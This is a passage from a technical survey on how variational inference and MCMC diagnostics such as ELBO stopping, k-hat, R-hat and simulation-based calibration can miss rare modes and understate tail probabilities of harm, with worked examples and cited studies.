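| 0.8 | 0.36 | 76% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.51 |
| 0.95 | 0.0975 | 46% | 4 × 10⁻²² | 1.16 |

At a correlation of 0.95, the reported 95% interval runs from −0.61 to 0.61 and contains less than half of the true marginal probability. If a value above 3 means harm, the fit understates the probability of harm by a factor of more than $10^{18}$. Correlations this strong arise whenever the data determine a combination of two unknowns much better than either one alone. For example, a test may show how often a system fails but not which of two components is responsible.

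The shrinkage comes from the direction of the divergence. $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ averages $\log(q/p)$ over draws from $q$, so it heavily penalizes $q$ for putting probability where the posterior has almost none. The posterior here is a narrow diagonal ridge, while an independent fit with equal variances has circular contours. The fit has to be about as narrow as the ridge to stay within it, so it misses most of the ridge's length.

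The iterations make this error hard to notice. If the software updates one variable at a time, each variance reaches its final, wrong value at its first update. The means eventually converge to exactly the right values, but at a correlation of 0.95 they close only about 10% of the remaining distance per round.

Even in this example, whether the fit is overconfident depends on which quantity the user asks about. At a correlation of 0.95, the sum of the two variables has a true variance of 3.9, but the fit gives 0.195. Their difference has a true variance of 0.1, and the fit again gives 0.195, nearly twice the true value.

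*The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (2023) describes two opposing effects on the entropy, or overall uncertainty, of such a fit. Narrower marginals lower the entropy, and ignoring the correlation raises it. In the example with correlation 0.95, the first effect lowers it by 2.33 and the second raises it by only 1.16. The fit is therefore too certain overall, as always happens when an independent normal fit minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ for a correlated normal posterior.

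### A missing mode

Suppose the posterior is an equal mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1, centred at −10 and 10, and the family contains only single normal distributions. If $q$ matches the mode at 10, the posterior density is almost exactly half of $q$'s wherever $q$ has appreciable probability. The log-ratio there is $\ln 2$, so $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. This fit misses half the posterior probability, yet its ELBO is only 0.69 below the maximum that any distribution could reach. A wide normal centred at 0 covers both modes, but even with the best choice of width its KL divergence is about 16, because much of its probability falls in the empty region between the modes. VI therefore selects the fit that misses a mode.

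A fit that perfectly matches a well-separated part of the posterior with probability $w$ has a KL divergence of $\ln(1/w)$. If the fit misses only a harmful mode with a probability of 1%, the divergence is about 0.01. If the mode's probability is one in a million, the divergence is about one millionth, which no one could detect in an ELBO estimated from random draws. The ELBO therefore improves less from including a harmful mode the rarer that mode is. The optimiser also evaluates the ELBO at points drawn from $q$, so a mode that $q$ never reaches has no influence on where $q$ moves next. If the optimisation instead starts near the 1% mode, it may stay there, with a KL divergence of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$.

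In *Variational Inference in Location-Scale Families*, Margossian and Saul (2024) used the same mixture to find out when VI stops placing its fit at the centre. They fixed the width of the fit and varied only its position. With the modes at −1 and 1, the best position was 0, the true mean. With the modes at −10 and 10, the ELBO was still flat at 0, but 0 was now worse than any position near it, and the fit moved to one of the modes.

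### The opposite divergence

One can instead minimise $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which averages $\log(p/q)$ over draws from the posterior. The penalty is severe where the posterior has probability and $q$ has almost none, so $q$ spreads out. If $q$ is restricted to normal distributions, the best fit has the same mean and covariance as the posterior. On the two-mode posterior, it has mean 0 and variance 101, so it covers both modes but peaks at 0, where the posterior has almost no probability.

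On the correlated pair, the best independent fit now has the correct variance of 1 for each variable, so it gives the correct value for each variable's chance of exceeding 3. But it still treats the variables as independent. At a correlation of 0.95, the chance that both exceed 3 is about 8 × 10⁻⁴, but the fit gives 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, which is too low by a factor of more than 400. If the variables stood for stress on two safeguards, the fit would be right about each safeguard but would greatly underestimate the chance that both fail together.

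*Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul, 2024) proves that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. It considers three measures of uncertainty: the variance of each variable, its precision (the corresponding diagonal entry of the inverse covariance matrix), and the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the overall volume of the distribution. If the posterior has any correlations, a fit with independent variables can match at most one of the three. For normal distributions, minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ matches the precisions, and minimising $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ matches the variances. The Rényi divergences, a family that interpolates between the two, give variances in between. One of them matches the determinant, but which one depends on the posterior. Divergences that compare the slopes of the log densities can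 fail by giving a variance of zero or infinity.

$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is hard to minimise in practice because it requires averages over the posterior, which the user doesn't have. Some methods approximate it, but most software minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ instead.

### When the variance comes out too large

VI can also overestimate uncertainty, so widening every interval to correct for its tendency towards overconfidence would be a mistake for some models. Yao and colleagues fitted a standard teaching example in which eight schools each report the estimated effect of a treatment. In the model, the true effects vary around a common mean with an unknown standard deviation $\tau$. When $\tau$ is small, the effects must lie close together, so the posterior is shaped like a funnel. Its density is highest at the tip, where $\tau = 0$, but the ELBO rewards entropy, which keeps a normal fit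 out of the narrow end. VI therefore overestimated $\tau$, and with it the posterior variance of all eight effects.

Rewriting the model so that each school's effect is the common mean plus $\tau$ times a standardised deviation removed most of the funnel and made the fit much better. However, VI then underestimated $\tau$ on average over simulated data sets. The two versions are mathematically the same model, so the choice of coordinates alone changed the direction of the error.

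### Stopping when the ELBO stops changing

The examples so far assume that the optimiser has found the best fit. In practice, software usually estimates the ELBO and its gradient from random draws, and often from a random subset of the data. A common rule stops the run when a running mean or median of the relative change in the ELBO falls below a threshold, usually 0.01 by default.

A relative threshold of 1% is 100 units when the ELBO is around −10,000. Losing half the posterior lowers the ELBO by 0.69 units, and getting a tail probability wrong by a factor of $10^{18}$ lowers it by 1.16, so the effects of such errors are far too small for the rule to detect.

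Dhaka, Catalina and colleagues (2020), in *Robust, Accurate Stochastic Optimization for Variational Inference*, isolated the numerical error by fitting linear regressions whose exact posterior belonged to the family, so a perfect optimiser would have made no error. The change-in-ELBO rule stopped the optimiser too early, and the resulting error grew with the number of unknowns. When they tightened the threshold, the rule never triggered because the ELBO estimates were too noisy. The right threshold depends on the step size, the noise and the scale of the ELBO, and users generally have to find it by trial and error.

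If the step size stays constant, the parameters keep fluctuating around the optimum even in a long run. Under simplifying assumptions, their expected squared distance from the optimum is proportional to the number of parameters. A normal distribution over 70 unknowns with a full covariance matrix has 2,485 covariance parameters, so small fluctuations in each one add up.

Dhaka and colleagues therefore treated the optimiser's path as if it were an MCMC chain. They waited until R-hat indicated that the parameters had stopped drifting, then averaged them until the estimated error of the average was small. In the table, $\hat k$ is a measure of fit explained in the next subsection. Values above 0.7 mean the fit is unreliable.

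| Model | Change-in-ELBO rule: iterations | $\hat k$ | New rule: iterations | $\hat k$ with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, Boston data | 2,100 | 0.90 | 5,900 | 0.06 |
| Regression, Concrete data | 1,800 | 2.65 | 3,900 | 0.09 |
| Eight schools, original form | 1,100 | 0.98 | 6,200 | 0.78 |
| Small neural network | 1,200 | 32.6 | 10,000 (limit reached) | 10.6 |

Most of the error in the two regressions was numerical, and more iterations and averaging removed it. The eight-schools model improved only slightly because its error came mostly from the approximation, since the funnel lies outside the variational family. On a larger hierarchical model, the old stopping rule never triggered in 15,000 iterations, while the new one stopped the run at 9,500 with an acceptable fit.

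In *Going NUTS with ADVI*, Krajevski and Tojtovska Ribarski (2026) provide a recent example of both kinds of error. They used VI to fit a forecasting model to the daily views of a Wikipedia page, and compared it with a well-converged MCMC run. They judged from a plot of the ELBO that VI had converged after about 80,000 iterations. But by 100,000 iterations, the mean squared error of the mean-field forecasts had fallen from 1.28 to 0.71, so at least part of the earlier error came from stopping too soon. Even at the end, the mean-field fit was overconfident about the slope of the trend, while a normal fit that allowed correlations was too uncertain about it. The mean-field forecasts were still nearly as accurate as those from MCMC (0.67), so the poor posterior might not have mattered much for forecasting alone.

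### The k-hat diagnostic

Yao and colleagues wanted a check that does not depend on the ELBO. They draw a sample $x_1, \dots, x_S$ from the finished fit and compute the importance ratios

$$r_s = \frac{p(x_s, y)}{q(x_s)}.$$

If $q$ were exact, all the ratios would be equal. If $q$ is too narrow, a few draws from its edges land where the posterior is much denser than $q$, and their ratios are very large. The diagnostic measures how heavy this upper tail is by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest $\min(S/5, 3\sqrt{S})$ ratios. The estimated shape parameter is $\hat k$. Multiplying every ratio by a constant does not change $\hat k$, so the user does not need the posterior's normalising constant.

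A Pareto tail with shape $k$ has finite moments only up to order $1/k$. When $k$ is below 0.5, the ratios have finite variance, and Yao and colleagues regard the fit as close to the posterior. They consider the fit imperfect but usable when $k$ is between 0.5 and 0.7, and advise against relying on it above 0.7. When $k$ is below 0.7, the method can also improve the fit by replacing the largest ratios with smoother values from the Pareto distribution and reweighting the draws with the smoothed ratios.

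Their experiments show that the diagnostic finds problems that other checks miss. In a linear regression with 100 predictors, $\hat k$ was 0.61 when the ELBO threshold was strict ($10^{-5}$) and 4.4 when it was the default 0.01. In a logistic regression, increasing the correlation between the predictors made the mean-field fit worse, and $\hat k$ rose past 0.7. The fit's score for predicting held-out data also rose, because the prediction task had become easier, so anyone who monitored that score would have thought the fit was improving. In the eight-schools model, $\hat k$ fell from 1.00 to 0.64 when they rewrote the model.

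The worst case was a cancer classifier with 7,129 genetic features and only 72 observations. VI took a few minutes and MCMC took hours, but $\hat k$ was 9.8. For one feature, the posterior had two modes, but VI's approximation was a sharp spike at zero effect, which missed the mode in which the feature mattered.

For the correlated pair of normal variables, a hand calculation shows that the true $k$ equals the correlation. At a correlation of 0.95, the diagnostic should therefore flag the fit. At 0.7, $k$ is right at the threshold, yet the fit understates the chance of exceeding 3 by a factor of about 100, as the table of correlated pairs shows. Reweighting is unlikely to help much, because about 87% of the time 10,000 draws from the fit will contain no value above 3, and the reweighted estimate is then zero. The thresholds are sensible for averages such as means and variances, but a passing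 $\hat k$ is not enough to trust a small tail probability.

$\hat k$ can also fail to detect that $q$ has missed a whole mode. In Yao and colleagues' example, the posterior has 80% of its probability in one narrow mode and 20% in another. If $q$ matches either mode, every draw has practically the same ratio, so $k$ is 0, as it would be for a perfect fit. Any measure computed only from draws of $q$ has this weakness, including $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. In models with many unknowns, a missed mode usually distorts the fit elsewhere too, as in the cancer classifier, and $\hat k$ can then detect it. Detection is less likely when the mode is rare and well separated.

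As with MCMC chains, starting several optimisations from widely spread points can reveal a second mode if at least one of them reaches it. When Dhaka and colleagues ran four optimisations on their small neural network, R-hat reached 4.8, far above their limit of 1.1. But very few starts may reach a rare mode. Simulation-based calibration draws the true values from the prior, so its choice of values does not depend on where $q$ is concentrated.

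### Which summaries a restricted family gets right

Many users of VI want only a point estimate, and VI often gives a good one. Zhao and Marriott (2013), in *Diagnostics for Variational Bayes approximations*, found that the posterior means were good but the variances could be too small. Since 2024, several papers have explained when the means are exact.

Margossian and Saul proved that VI recovers the exact mean if the posterior is symmetric about a point, its log density is concave, and the family consists of symmetric distributions that can be moved anywhere. When $q$ is centred on the posterior's point of symmetry, the slope of the log posterior on one side cancels the slope on the other, so moving $q$ does not improve the ELBO. Concavity guarantees that no other centre gives as high an ELBO. The mean is exact even if the fit leaves out all correlations and has the wrong tails. If the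 posterior's contours are also ellipses and the family allows correlations, VI recovers the correlation matrix too.

Real posteriors are rarely perfectly symmetric. In a logistic regression, Margossian and Saul found that VI's mean was accurate with no data, when the posterior is just the symmetric prior, and with 128 observations, when it is nearly normal, but less accurate with 4. They then compared VI with long MCMC runs on eight targets, and the errors in the mean tended to grow with asymmetry. For a disease-mapping model with 102 unknowns, the average error was 2.6% for the means and 0.017 for the correlations, but the average relative error in the covariances was 529%. Covariances close to zero probably inflate that figure, but a fit can still have accurate means and correlations and the wrong scale.

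Margossian, Rankin and Saul (2025), in *Generalized Guarantees for Variational Inference in the Presence of Even and Elliptical Symmetry*, extended the results to heavy-tailed posteriors with elliptical contours and a single mode, and to many other divergences. They also covered posteriors that are symmetric in only some of their variables. In an idealised funnel, VI finds the exact means and correlations of the variables that spread out symmetrically, even though the variable that controls the spread is asymmetric. These results still don't determine the overall scale of the covariance, which Margossian et al. warn may be arbitrarily small or large. When they fitted a normal distribution to a heavy-tailed target with several divergences, each gave the same correct mean and correlation but a different variance, so agreement between methods on the mean is no evidence about the variance.

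Marks, Paccagnan and van der Wilk (2026), in *Symmetry Guarantees Statistic Recovery in Variational Inference*, found the general principle behind these results. Suppose a transformation, such as a reflection or rotation, leaves the posterior unchanged and keeps every member of the family within the family. Applying it to a best fit then gives an equally good fit. If there is only one best fit, the transformation must leave it unchanged, so the fit shares the posterior's symmetry. Any summary that the symmetry completely determines is then exact.

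The condition that there is only one best fit is essential. In the two-mode example, reflection turns the fit at 10 into the equally good fit at −10. Neither is symmetric, and both have the wrong mean. Marks and colleagues give a similar example on a sphere, with a posterior that is symmetric around an axis. Once a parameter of the posterior passes a threshold, the best fits form a circle around that axis. None of them points along it, but an optimiser would still converge to one of them.

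Symmetry can determine a centre, an axis or a correlation, but not how much probability lies beyond a given distance from the centre. These theorems therefore support using VI for a best guess, but give no comparable support for using it to estimate a probability of harm that depends on the tail. A safety certificate computed from a variational posterior calls for the same caution, because it bounds probabilities under $q$, which may be very different from those under the exact posterior.

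## Markov chain Monte Carlo: diagnostics that chains can pass without converging

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) uses a random walk that converges to the exact posterior, not to a simpler distribution that replaces it. A run that gives a wrong answer has therefore stopped too early, and more steps would correct the error. But the number of steps needed can be far more than any computer could run, and the standard diagnostics may give no warning.

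### The Metropolis step

The simplest rule for such a walk is the Metropolis step. From the current values $x$, the algorithm proposes new values $x'$ by a method that would be equally likely to propose the reverse move. It accepts the proposal with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(x')\,p(y \mid x')}{p(x)\,p(y \mid x)}\right)$$

and otherwise stays at $x$ and counts it again. The normalising constant cancels from the ratio, so nobody has to compute it.

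In the company's defect test, suppose each step proposes to change either the model's state or the monitor's, with equal probability. A proposal to move from "sound model, broken monitor" (prior × likelihood 0.090) to "defective model, broken monitor" (0.010) is accepted one time in nine, and the reverse proposal is always accepted. Once the chain follows the posterior, which gives these states probabilities of 0.45 and 0.05, it makes the two moves equally often, because 0.45 × 1/9 = 0.05 × 1. The same holds for every other pair of states, so the distribution stops changing. If the chain starts from a sound model and a working monitor, the probability that it is in a state with a defective model is 37.9% after six steps and 37.0%, the exact answer, after 20.

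Early draws depend on the starting point, so users discard them as *burn-in*, or warmup. A chain *mixes* well if its draws quickly stop depending on the starting point and it moves freely through the whole posterior. For most real models, nobody knows how many steps this takes. Bhatnagar and colleagues give the example of a chain on $2^{100}$ states, which might need 1,000 steps or $2^{50}$.

Successive draws are also correlated, so they carry less information than independent ones. If $\rho_t$ is the correlation between draws $t$ steps apart, the effective sample size of $N$ draws is

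$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + 2\sum_{t\ge 1}\rho_t}.$$

If each draw has a correlation of 0.9 with the next and the correlation decays geometrically, the effective sample size is the number of draws divided by 19, so 20,000 draws give about 1,050. As *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?* (2023) points out, the effective sample size is specific to each estimate and can differ greatly between estimates from the same chains. An effective sample size of 400 gives a mean to within about a twentieth of a posterior standard deviation, but it is far too small for estimating the probability of a 1-in-10,000 harm.

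### R-hat

Most users run several chains from different starting points and compare them with R-hat. Let $W$ be the average variance within a chain and $B$ the variance of the chains' means. Up to small corrections,

$$\hat R = \sqrt{1 + B/W}.$$

If the chains have all explored the same distribution, their means are nearly equal and R-hat is close to 1. Under the usual limit of 1.01, the standard deviation of the means can be up to about 14% of the standard deviation within a chain. Software also splits each chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains, so that if a chain is still drifting, its two halves will have different means.

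R-hat can also stay high when the output is good. In *Nested $\hat R$*, Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) studied hundreds of short chains run in parallel. They showed that R-hat typically stays above 1.01 until each chain has about 50 effective draws, even if every chain has fully converged. In one test with 512 chains, a single draw from each gave the accuracy they wanted, yet R-hat could remain above 1.01 after 1,000 draws. Their nested version starts each group of chains at a common point and compares the group averages. Averaging within a group cancels chance noise but keeps any dependence on the starting point.

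### Disagreements that the older R-hat missed

Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, simulated sets of four chains with 1,000 draws each, one of which was wrong. In the first case, the bad chain had a third of the variance of the others, as happens when a chain stays near the middle of the posterior. The means agreed, so the between-chain variance $B$ was close to zero. In the second case, the draws came from a Cauchy distribution, which has infinite variance, and the bad chain was shifted two units from the rest. A few enormous values inflated the within-chain variance $W$ and hid the shift. In 1,000 repetitions of each case, R-hat was always well under 1.1, the limit most people used at the time.

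Their repair has two parts. To deal with infinite variance, they pool the draws from all chains, replace each draw with its rank, and convert the ranks to values that follow a bell curve, so that extreme draws can't dominate. To detect unequal variances, they "fold" the draws by replacing each with its distance from the median. A chain that stays in the middle has smaller distances than the others, so a difference in spread becomes a difference in means. Software computes R-hat both ways and reports the larger value.

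They also tightened the R-hat limit from 1.1 to 1.01, because R-hat can dip below 1.1 well before convergence if early steps pull all the chains towards the centre and later steps spread them out again. They recommend at least four chains and a total effective sample size above 400.

For the tails, they compute effective sample sizes for the 5% and 95% quantiles and report the smaller one. The eight-schools model, whose funnel shape caused a poor variational fit, shows the benefit. With the model in its original form, the spread between schools had an effective sample size of 67 for the bulk of the distribution and 82 for the tails, and the chains hardly explored small values of the spread. After the same rewriting that improved the variational fit, the chains passed every diagnostic.

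The 5% quantile is still far from the probabilities that matter for severe harms. A user can apply the same diagnostics to an indicator that equals 1 for harmful draws and 0 for the rest. But if no chain has produced a harmful draw, the indicator is always 0, so $B$ and $W$ are both zero and R-hat is undefined.

### Local R-hat and rare events

Vehtari and colleagues acknowledged that their version "can be defeated too". Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2023), in *On the use of a local $\hat{R}$ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic*, did so with chains that had different distributions but the same mean and the same average distance from the median. Their alternative computes R-hat on the indicator of whether a draw is below a threshold $x$, repeats this for every $x$, and reports the maximum. If the $m$ chains have settled into distributions with cumulative probabilities $F_1(x),\dots,F_m(x)$,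 the local value is

$$R(x) = \sqrt{1 + \frac{\sum_{j<k}\big(F_j(x)-F_k(x)\big)^2}{m\sum_j F_j(x)\big(1-F_j(x)\big)}}.$$

This diagnostic equals 1 at every threshold only if all the chains have the same distribution, so with enough draws its maximum over thresholds can reveal any difference in a single variable. For four chains with an effective sample size of 400, a limit of 1.02 on that maximum gives a false alarm about 5% of the time.

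Local R-hat can also miss disagreement between chains about rare events. Suppose three chains never enter a harmful region beyond some threshold, and the fourth spends 0.1% of its time there. The local R-hat at that threshold is about 1.0004, which passes easily, even though three chains give a zero probability of harm and the fourth does not. The fourth chain would have to spend 2.6% of its time in the region to push the value above 1.01. R-hat measures disagreement relative to the variance of the indicator, so when an event is rare, even a large ratio between two chains' probabilities barely raises it. Comparing the chains' harm frequencies directly is a better check.

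Chains can also match on each variable separately but differ in how the variables are related. Moins and colleagues compared a chain with no correlation between two variables and a chain with a correlation of 0.9. An older multivariate R-hat was mostly between 1 and 1.01. Their own multivariate version detected the difference, but it is not very sensitive to positive correlation. It cannot exceed 1.038 even when the variables are independent in one chain and rise and fall in perfect step in the other, and the suggested limit for four chains is 1.03. In the earlier example, the first chain would show the two safeguards failing together only by chance, while the second would show them always failing together.

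### Agreement between chains that are all wrong

These repairs make R-hat better at detecting differences between chains, but it still can't detect an error that all the chains share. In the example by Matsui Smola, four chains passed both checks but missed half of the target. The target's two modes are ten-dimensional bell curves with centres 16 standard deviations apart, and the sampler is a version of the Metropolis algorithm that steers its proposals towards higher probability.

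The density halfway between the centres is about $10^{-14}$ of its peak, and by a rough calculation a chain would take several hundred trillion steps or more, on average, to cross. The effective sample size was always above 4,800, which is badly misleading. Along the line joining the two centres, the target has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 8.06, but the chains give a mean of 8. Their 80,000 draws estimate the mean about as accurately as a single independent draw from the target would.

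Smola separates the two kinds of error exactly. Represent chain $i$'s discrepancy from the target by a vector $\delta_i$, and let $\bar\delta$ be the average over $C$ chains. Then

$$\frac1C\sum_i\|\delta_i\|^2 = \|\bar\delta\|^2 + \frac1C\sum_i\|\delta_i-\bar\delta\|^2.$$

The left-hand side is the chains' average squared error. The first term on the right is the error they share, and the second is their disagreement. R-hat and every other comparison between chains can detect only the disagreement.

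The table applies this to the same target, assuming each chain is equally likely to start in either mode. R-hat is the basic version, measured along the line between the centres.

| Chains in each mode | Chance of this split | Shared error | Disagreement | R-hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 12.5% | 100% | 0% | 1.0 |
| 3 and 1 | 50% | 25% | 75% | 8.1 |
| 2 and 2 | 37.5% | 0% | 100% | 9.3 |

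Even with ideally dispersed starts, four chains have a one-in-eight chance of missing half the distribution and still passing the diagnostic. The bottom row has the highest R-hat, but its pooled draws are correct because the individual chains' errors cancel.

Chains can also share an error when the posterior has only one mode. Margossian and colleagues analysed an idealised sampler on a bell-shaped posterior. Suppose the chains' starting points are centred ten posterior standard deviations from the true mean, with a spread of one standard deviation. According to their formulas, and ignoring chance noise, R-hat falls to 1.01 while the chains' mean is still off by 1.4 standard deviations. If harm corresponds to values more than three standard deviations from the true mean, on the side opposite the chains, the chains then understate its probability by a factor of about 250. For R-hat to stay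 above 1.01 until the error in the mean is below a tenth of a standard deviation, the starting points need a spread of more than 14 standard deviations. Starting points are therefore dispersed enough only if their spread is large compared with their distance from the true mean, and the user doesn't know that distance.

### Why no finite checklist is enough

Adding more diagnostics cannot guarantee that a chain that passes them has converged. Smola proves that for any finite set of diagnostics, some chain with the correct long-run distribution can pass every one exactly, at every finite time, without having converged. This holds even if each diagnostic compares the chain with the true posterior without sampling noise, which R-hat cannot do.

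The proof represents each distribution as a vector in an infinite-dimensional space. Different distributions have different vectors, and the average of a test function is the dot product of the distribution's vector with a fixed direction $v$. If $\delta$ is the difference between the chain's vector and the posterior's, a diagnostic in direction $v$ measures $\langle v,\delta\rangle$, and the chain passes if this is zero. The directions in a checklist of $m$ diagnostics span at most $m$ dimensions, and a chain with nonzero $\delta$ still passes every diagnostic if $\delta$ is at right angles to all of these directions.

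To show that a real chain can have such a $\delta$, Smola divides part of the space into $m+2$ regions and shifts probability between them. Keeping all $m$ readings and the total probability unchanged imposes $m+1$ linear equations on $m+2$ unknown shifts, so a nonzero solution always exists. The chain starts from this altered distribution. At each step it jumps to a fresh draw from the posterior with a small probability, and otherwise stays where it is. The error shrinks by the same factor at every step but never changes direction, so the checklist never detects it.

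In the company's four-state table, a chain can pass two diagnostics without converging. Suppose the diagnostics compare the chain's probabilities of a defect and of a broken monitor with the exact values, 0.37 and 0.5. Moving 0.135 of probability from each of the two single-fault states to the other two states changes neither diagnostic, but it raises the probability that both faults are present from 0.05 to 0.185. If the chain starts from these altered probabilities and jumps to a fresh draw from the exact distribution once in 1,000 steps on average, it still gives a probability of about 0.10 for both faults after 1,000 steps, while both diagnostics match the exact values throughout. With four states, adding the probability of both faults as a third diagnostic would reveal the error, but with continuous unknowns, any finite set of such diagnostics would leave some possible errors undetected.

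The theorem also applies to diagnostics that combine finitely many averages nonlinearly, such as variances. Even checking infinitely many averages may not be enough. On a circle, for example, a user could check the average of every cosine and still miss an imbalance described by a sine.

The theorem concerns the worst case and does not indicate how often real chains fail undetected. The error is chosen after the checklist, and the chain in the proof needs exact draws from the posterior, which would make MCMC unnecessary. Still, the result shows that passing a checklist of any length does not prove convergence.

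### A bound that needs extra assumptions

A guarantee becomes possible if the user can limit the part of the error that the diagnostics don't measure. Smola measures the total error by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the largest difference between the chain's average and the posterior's over a class of test functions of limited size. If $M_t$ bounds the part that the checklist measures at time $t$, including sampling noise, and $U_t$ bounds the rest, then by Pythagoras

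$$\text{MMD} \le \sqrt{M_t^2+U_t^2}.$$

One can obtain the bound $U_t$ by assuming a limit on how much the starting distribution's density differs from the posterior's, and combining this limit with how quickly the sampler removes errors in each direction. The best diagnostics come to match the directions in which the sampler is slowest. But the user has to justify the limit independently, because passing the checklist is not evidence that it holds. When Smola deliberately set the limit too low, the bound fell below the true discrepancy on several targets. Test runs that stay in one region also can't reveal the slow direction that leads to another region.

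The bound held in all 500 repetitions on each of five regression problems, but it used 16,384 independent chains and 65,536 independent draws from the exact posterior. Few users who could obtain such draws would need MCMC. When the sampler's behaviour also had to be estimated, the bound never fell below 0.37. In another set of problems, where the discrepancy cannot exceed 1.41, the allowance for sampling noise alone was 2.44 with only four chains. When Smola left out the allowances, 637 of 640 groups of 64 chains reached the tolerance of 0.10, but in 198 of these the discrepancy was still above it, and another 136 cases were unclear.

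A tolerance of 0.10 is also too coarse for rare harms. If the chains miss a mode with posterior probability $w$ but sample everything else correctly, the discrepancy is at most $1.41w$. The chains could therefore miss a dangerous mode with 7% of the posterior probability and remain within tolerance.

### The rare-mode calculation

Margossian and colleagues found that when R-hat fails on a target with several modes, the cause is often too few distinct starting points. Suppose a posterior has a safe mode and a dangerous one, chains cannot cross between them in any feasible run, and 1% of starting points lead to the dangerous mode. Four independent chains will all miss the dangerous mode with probability $0.99^4$, or about 96%. If they do, R-hat will be close to 1, and longer runs will bring it closer.

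If 1% of starting points lead a chain to a particular mode, 100 independent chains have a 37% chance of all missing it, and a 95% chance of finding it takes 299 chains. If one starting point in a million leads there, it takes about three million. The 1% depends on the starting points and the sampler, and the mode's posterior probability could be much larger or smaller.

In 4% of cases, at least one of the four chains finds the dangerous mode, and nearly always only one does. R-hat is then very high, and the user sees three chains that agree and one that doesn't, which is also what the user would see if one chain had failed. Smola cites recent papers in *Nature* and *Science* that use such diagnostics to assess convergence or to choose which chains to keep. In this example, discarding the chain that disagrees would remove the only evidence of danger. The user would need 473 chains for a 95%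 chance that at least two find the mode and agree with each other.

### The convergence graph

Gu, Lakatos and Hamis (2026), in *The MCMC convergence graph*, examine disagreements between chains by computing R-hat for every pair and drawing a graph that connects two chains if their R-hat is below a limit, by default 1.05. If all the chains form one group, they agree. Several separate groups suggest several modes, each found by more than one chain. An isolated chain has either found a mode on its own or failed to mix.

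Eight chains sampled an equal mixture of two bell curves. The ordinary R-hat was 5.7, which could have many causes, but the graph showed a group of five chains that agreed closely with each other and another group of three that did the same. A second test fitted a model of how a drug moves through the body to data from 65 people. R-hat was between 8 and 18 for four of the parameters and about 1 for the rest, and the graph again showed two groups. This split was harmless because the groups had opposite labels for the model's two interchangeable compartments, which makes no difference to the predicted drug concentrations.

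The graph shows only modes that at least one chain has visited, so it would not have helped in Smola's example. The size of a group also does not estimate the mode's probability, as the five-to-three split on an equal mixture shows. Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2020), in *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations*, weight the groups of chains to make their combined predictions as accurate as possible. This can improve forecasts, but the weights need not approach the posterior probabilities even with unlimited computation. If two of eight chains end up in a dangerous mode, the user knows that the mode exists but needs another method to estimate its probability.

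### The practitioners' reply

People who use MCMC professionally know most of this. The tutorial *Flexible and efficient Bayesian pharmacometrics modeling using Stan and Torsten, Part I* (2021) warns that all the chains may share the same bias even when R-hat is about 1. Diagnostics are still useful because passing them is a necessary condition for convergence. A set of chains that fails them usually has a real problem, and the check takes almost no effort. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) adds that new models often have large faults, especially coding errors, that become apparent after only a few iterations, so perfecting the convergence of such a model wastes time.

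This is a good defence for ordinary modelling, where a missed mode with 1% of the probability changes little. It is weaker when that 1% is the quantity of interest, and users then have to extend what the diagnostics can detect. Starting the chains from widely dispersed points helps, and Margossian and colleagues note that draws from the prior are often dispersed enough. Tests that use the posterior density as well as comparing chains can detect some errors that all the chains share.

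Another option is parallel tempering, which runs extra chains on flattened versions of the posterior and lets them exchange positions with the main chain. Raising the density of Smola's target to the power 1/32 increases the density at the midpoint from $10^{-14}$ of the peak to more than a third of it, so a chain on the flattened version crosses easily. Gu and colleagues caution that tempering can still miss modes. Flattening favours wide modes over narrow ones. If one of two equally probable modes in ten dimensions were ten times narrower than the other, it would have less than a billionth of the probability in the flattened version, and the extra chains would almost never find it.

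A team that knows the model well enough to describe the harmful outcome may be able to start a chain in the region that produces it, rather than relying on random starts to find that region. If the chain soon leaves, the region is probably not a separate mode, and the other chains could have reached it. If the chain stays while the others remain elsewhere, R-hat rises, and the team knows that its earlier runs missed a mode.

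## Tests of accuracy that do not rely on convergence

A convergence diagnostic measures how an algorithm's output is changing. Other tests compare the output with something outside the run, such as a true value the tester set in advance, the formula for the posterior density, or an exact answer. No finite set of diagnostics can certify every MCMC run, but these tests can show that an algorithm has converged to the wrong answer.

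### Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration requires a prior, a program that simulates data from the model, and an inference algorithm to test. The tester draws a parameter value from the prior, simulates a data set using that value, and runs the algorithm on that data set to get $L$ draws from its approximate posterior. The *rank* of the true value is the number of those draws that lie below it. If the true value is 0.3 and the draws are −0.5, 0.1, 0.9 and 1.4, the rank is 2. The tester repeats this many times and plots a histogram of the ranks.

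*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) proves that if the algorithm is exact, all the ranks from 0 to $L$ are equally likely. Given the data set, the true value and the algorithm's $L$ draws all come from the same posterior, so the true value is equally likely to fall at any position when the $L+1$ values are sorted. The same holds for any single number computed from the parameters, including a probability of harm.

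The table shows the results for $L=2$ when the exact posterior is a bell curve and the algorithm gets the centre right but the spread wrong. The last row is the mean-field fit to two variables with a correlation of 0.95.

| Algorithm's standard deviation (exact: 1) | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.8 | 35.4% | 29.1% | 35.4% |
| 0.31 | 43.2% | 13.5% | 43.2% |

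Overconfidence produces a U-shaped histogram because the true value too often falls outside the draws. Underconfidence produces a hump in the middle, and bias produces a slope. In the second row, the shortage in the middle reaches two standard errors only after about 500 data sets, though more draws per data set make the test more sensitive. The draws must also be independent, so *An approach to robust Bayesian regression in astronomy* (2024) runs each MCMC chain until it has produced $L$ independent draws.

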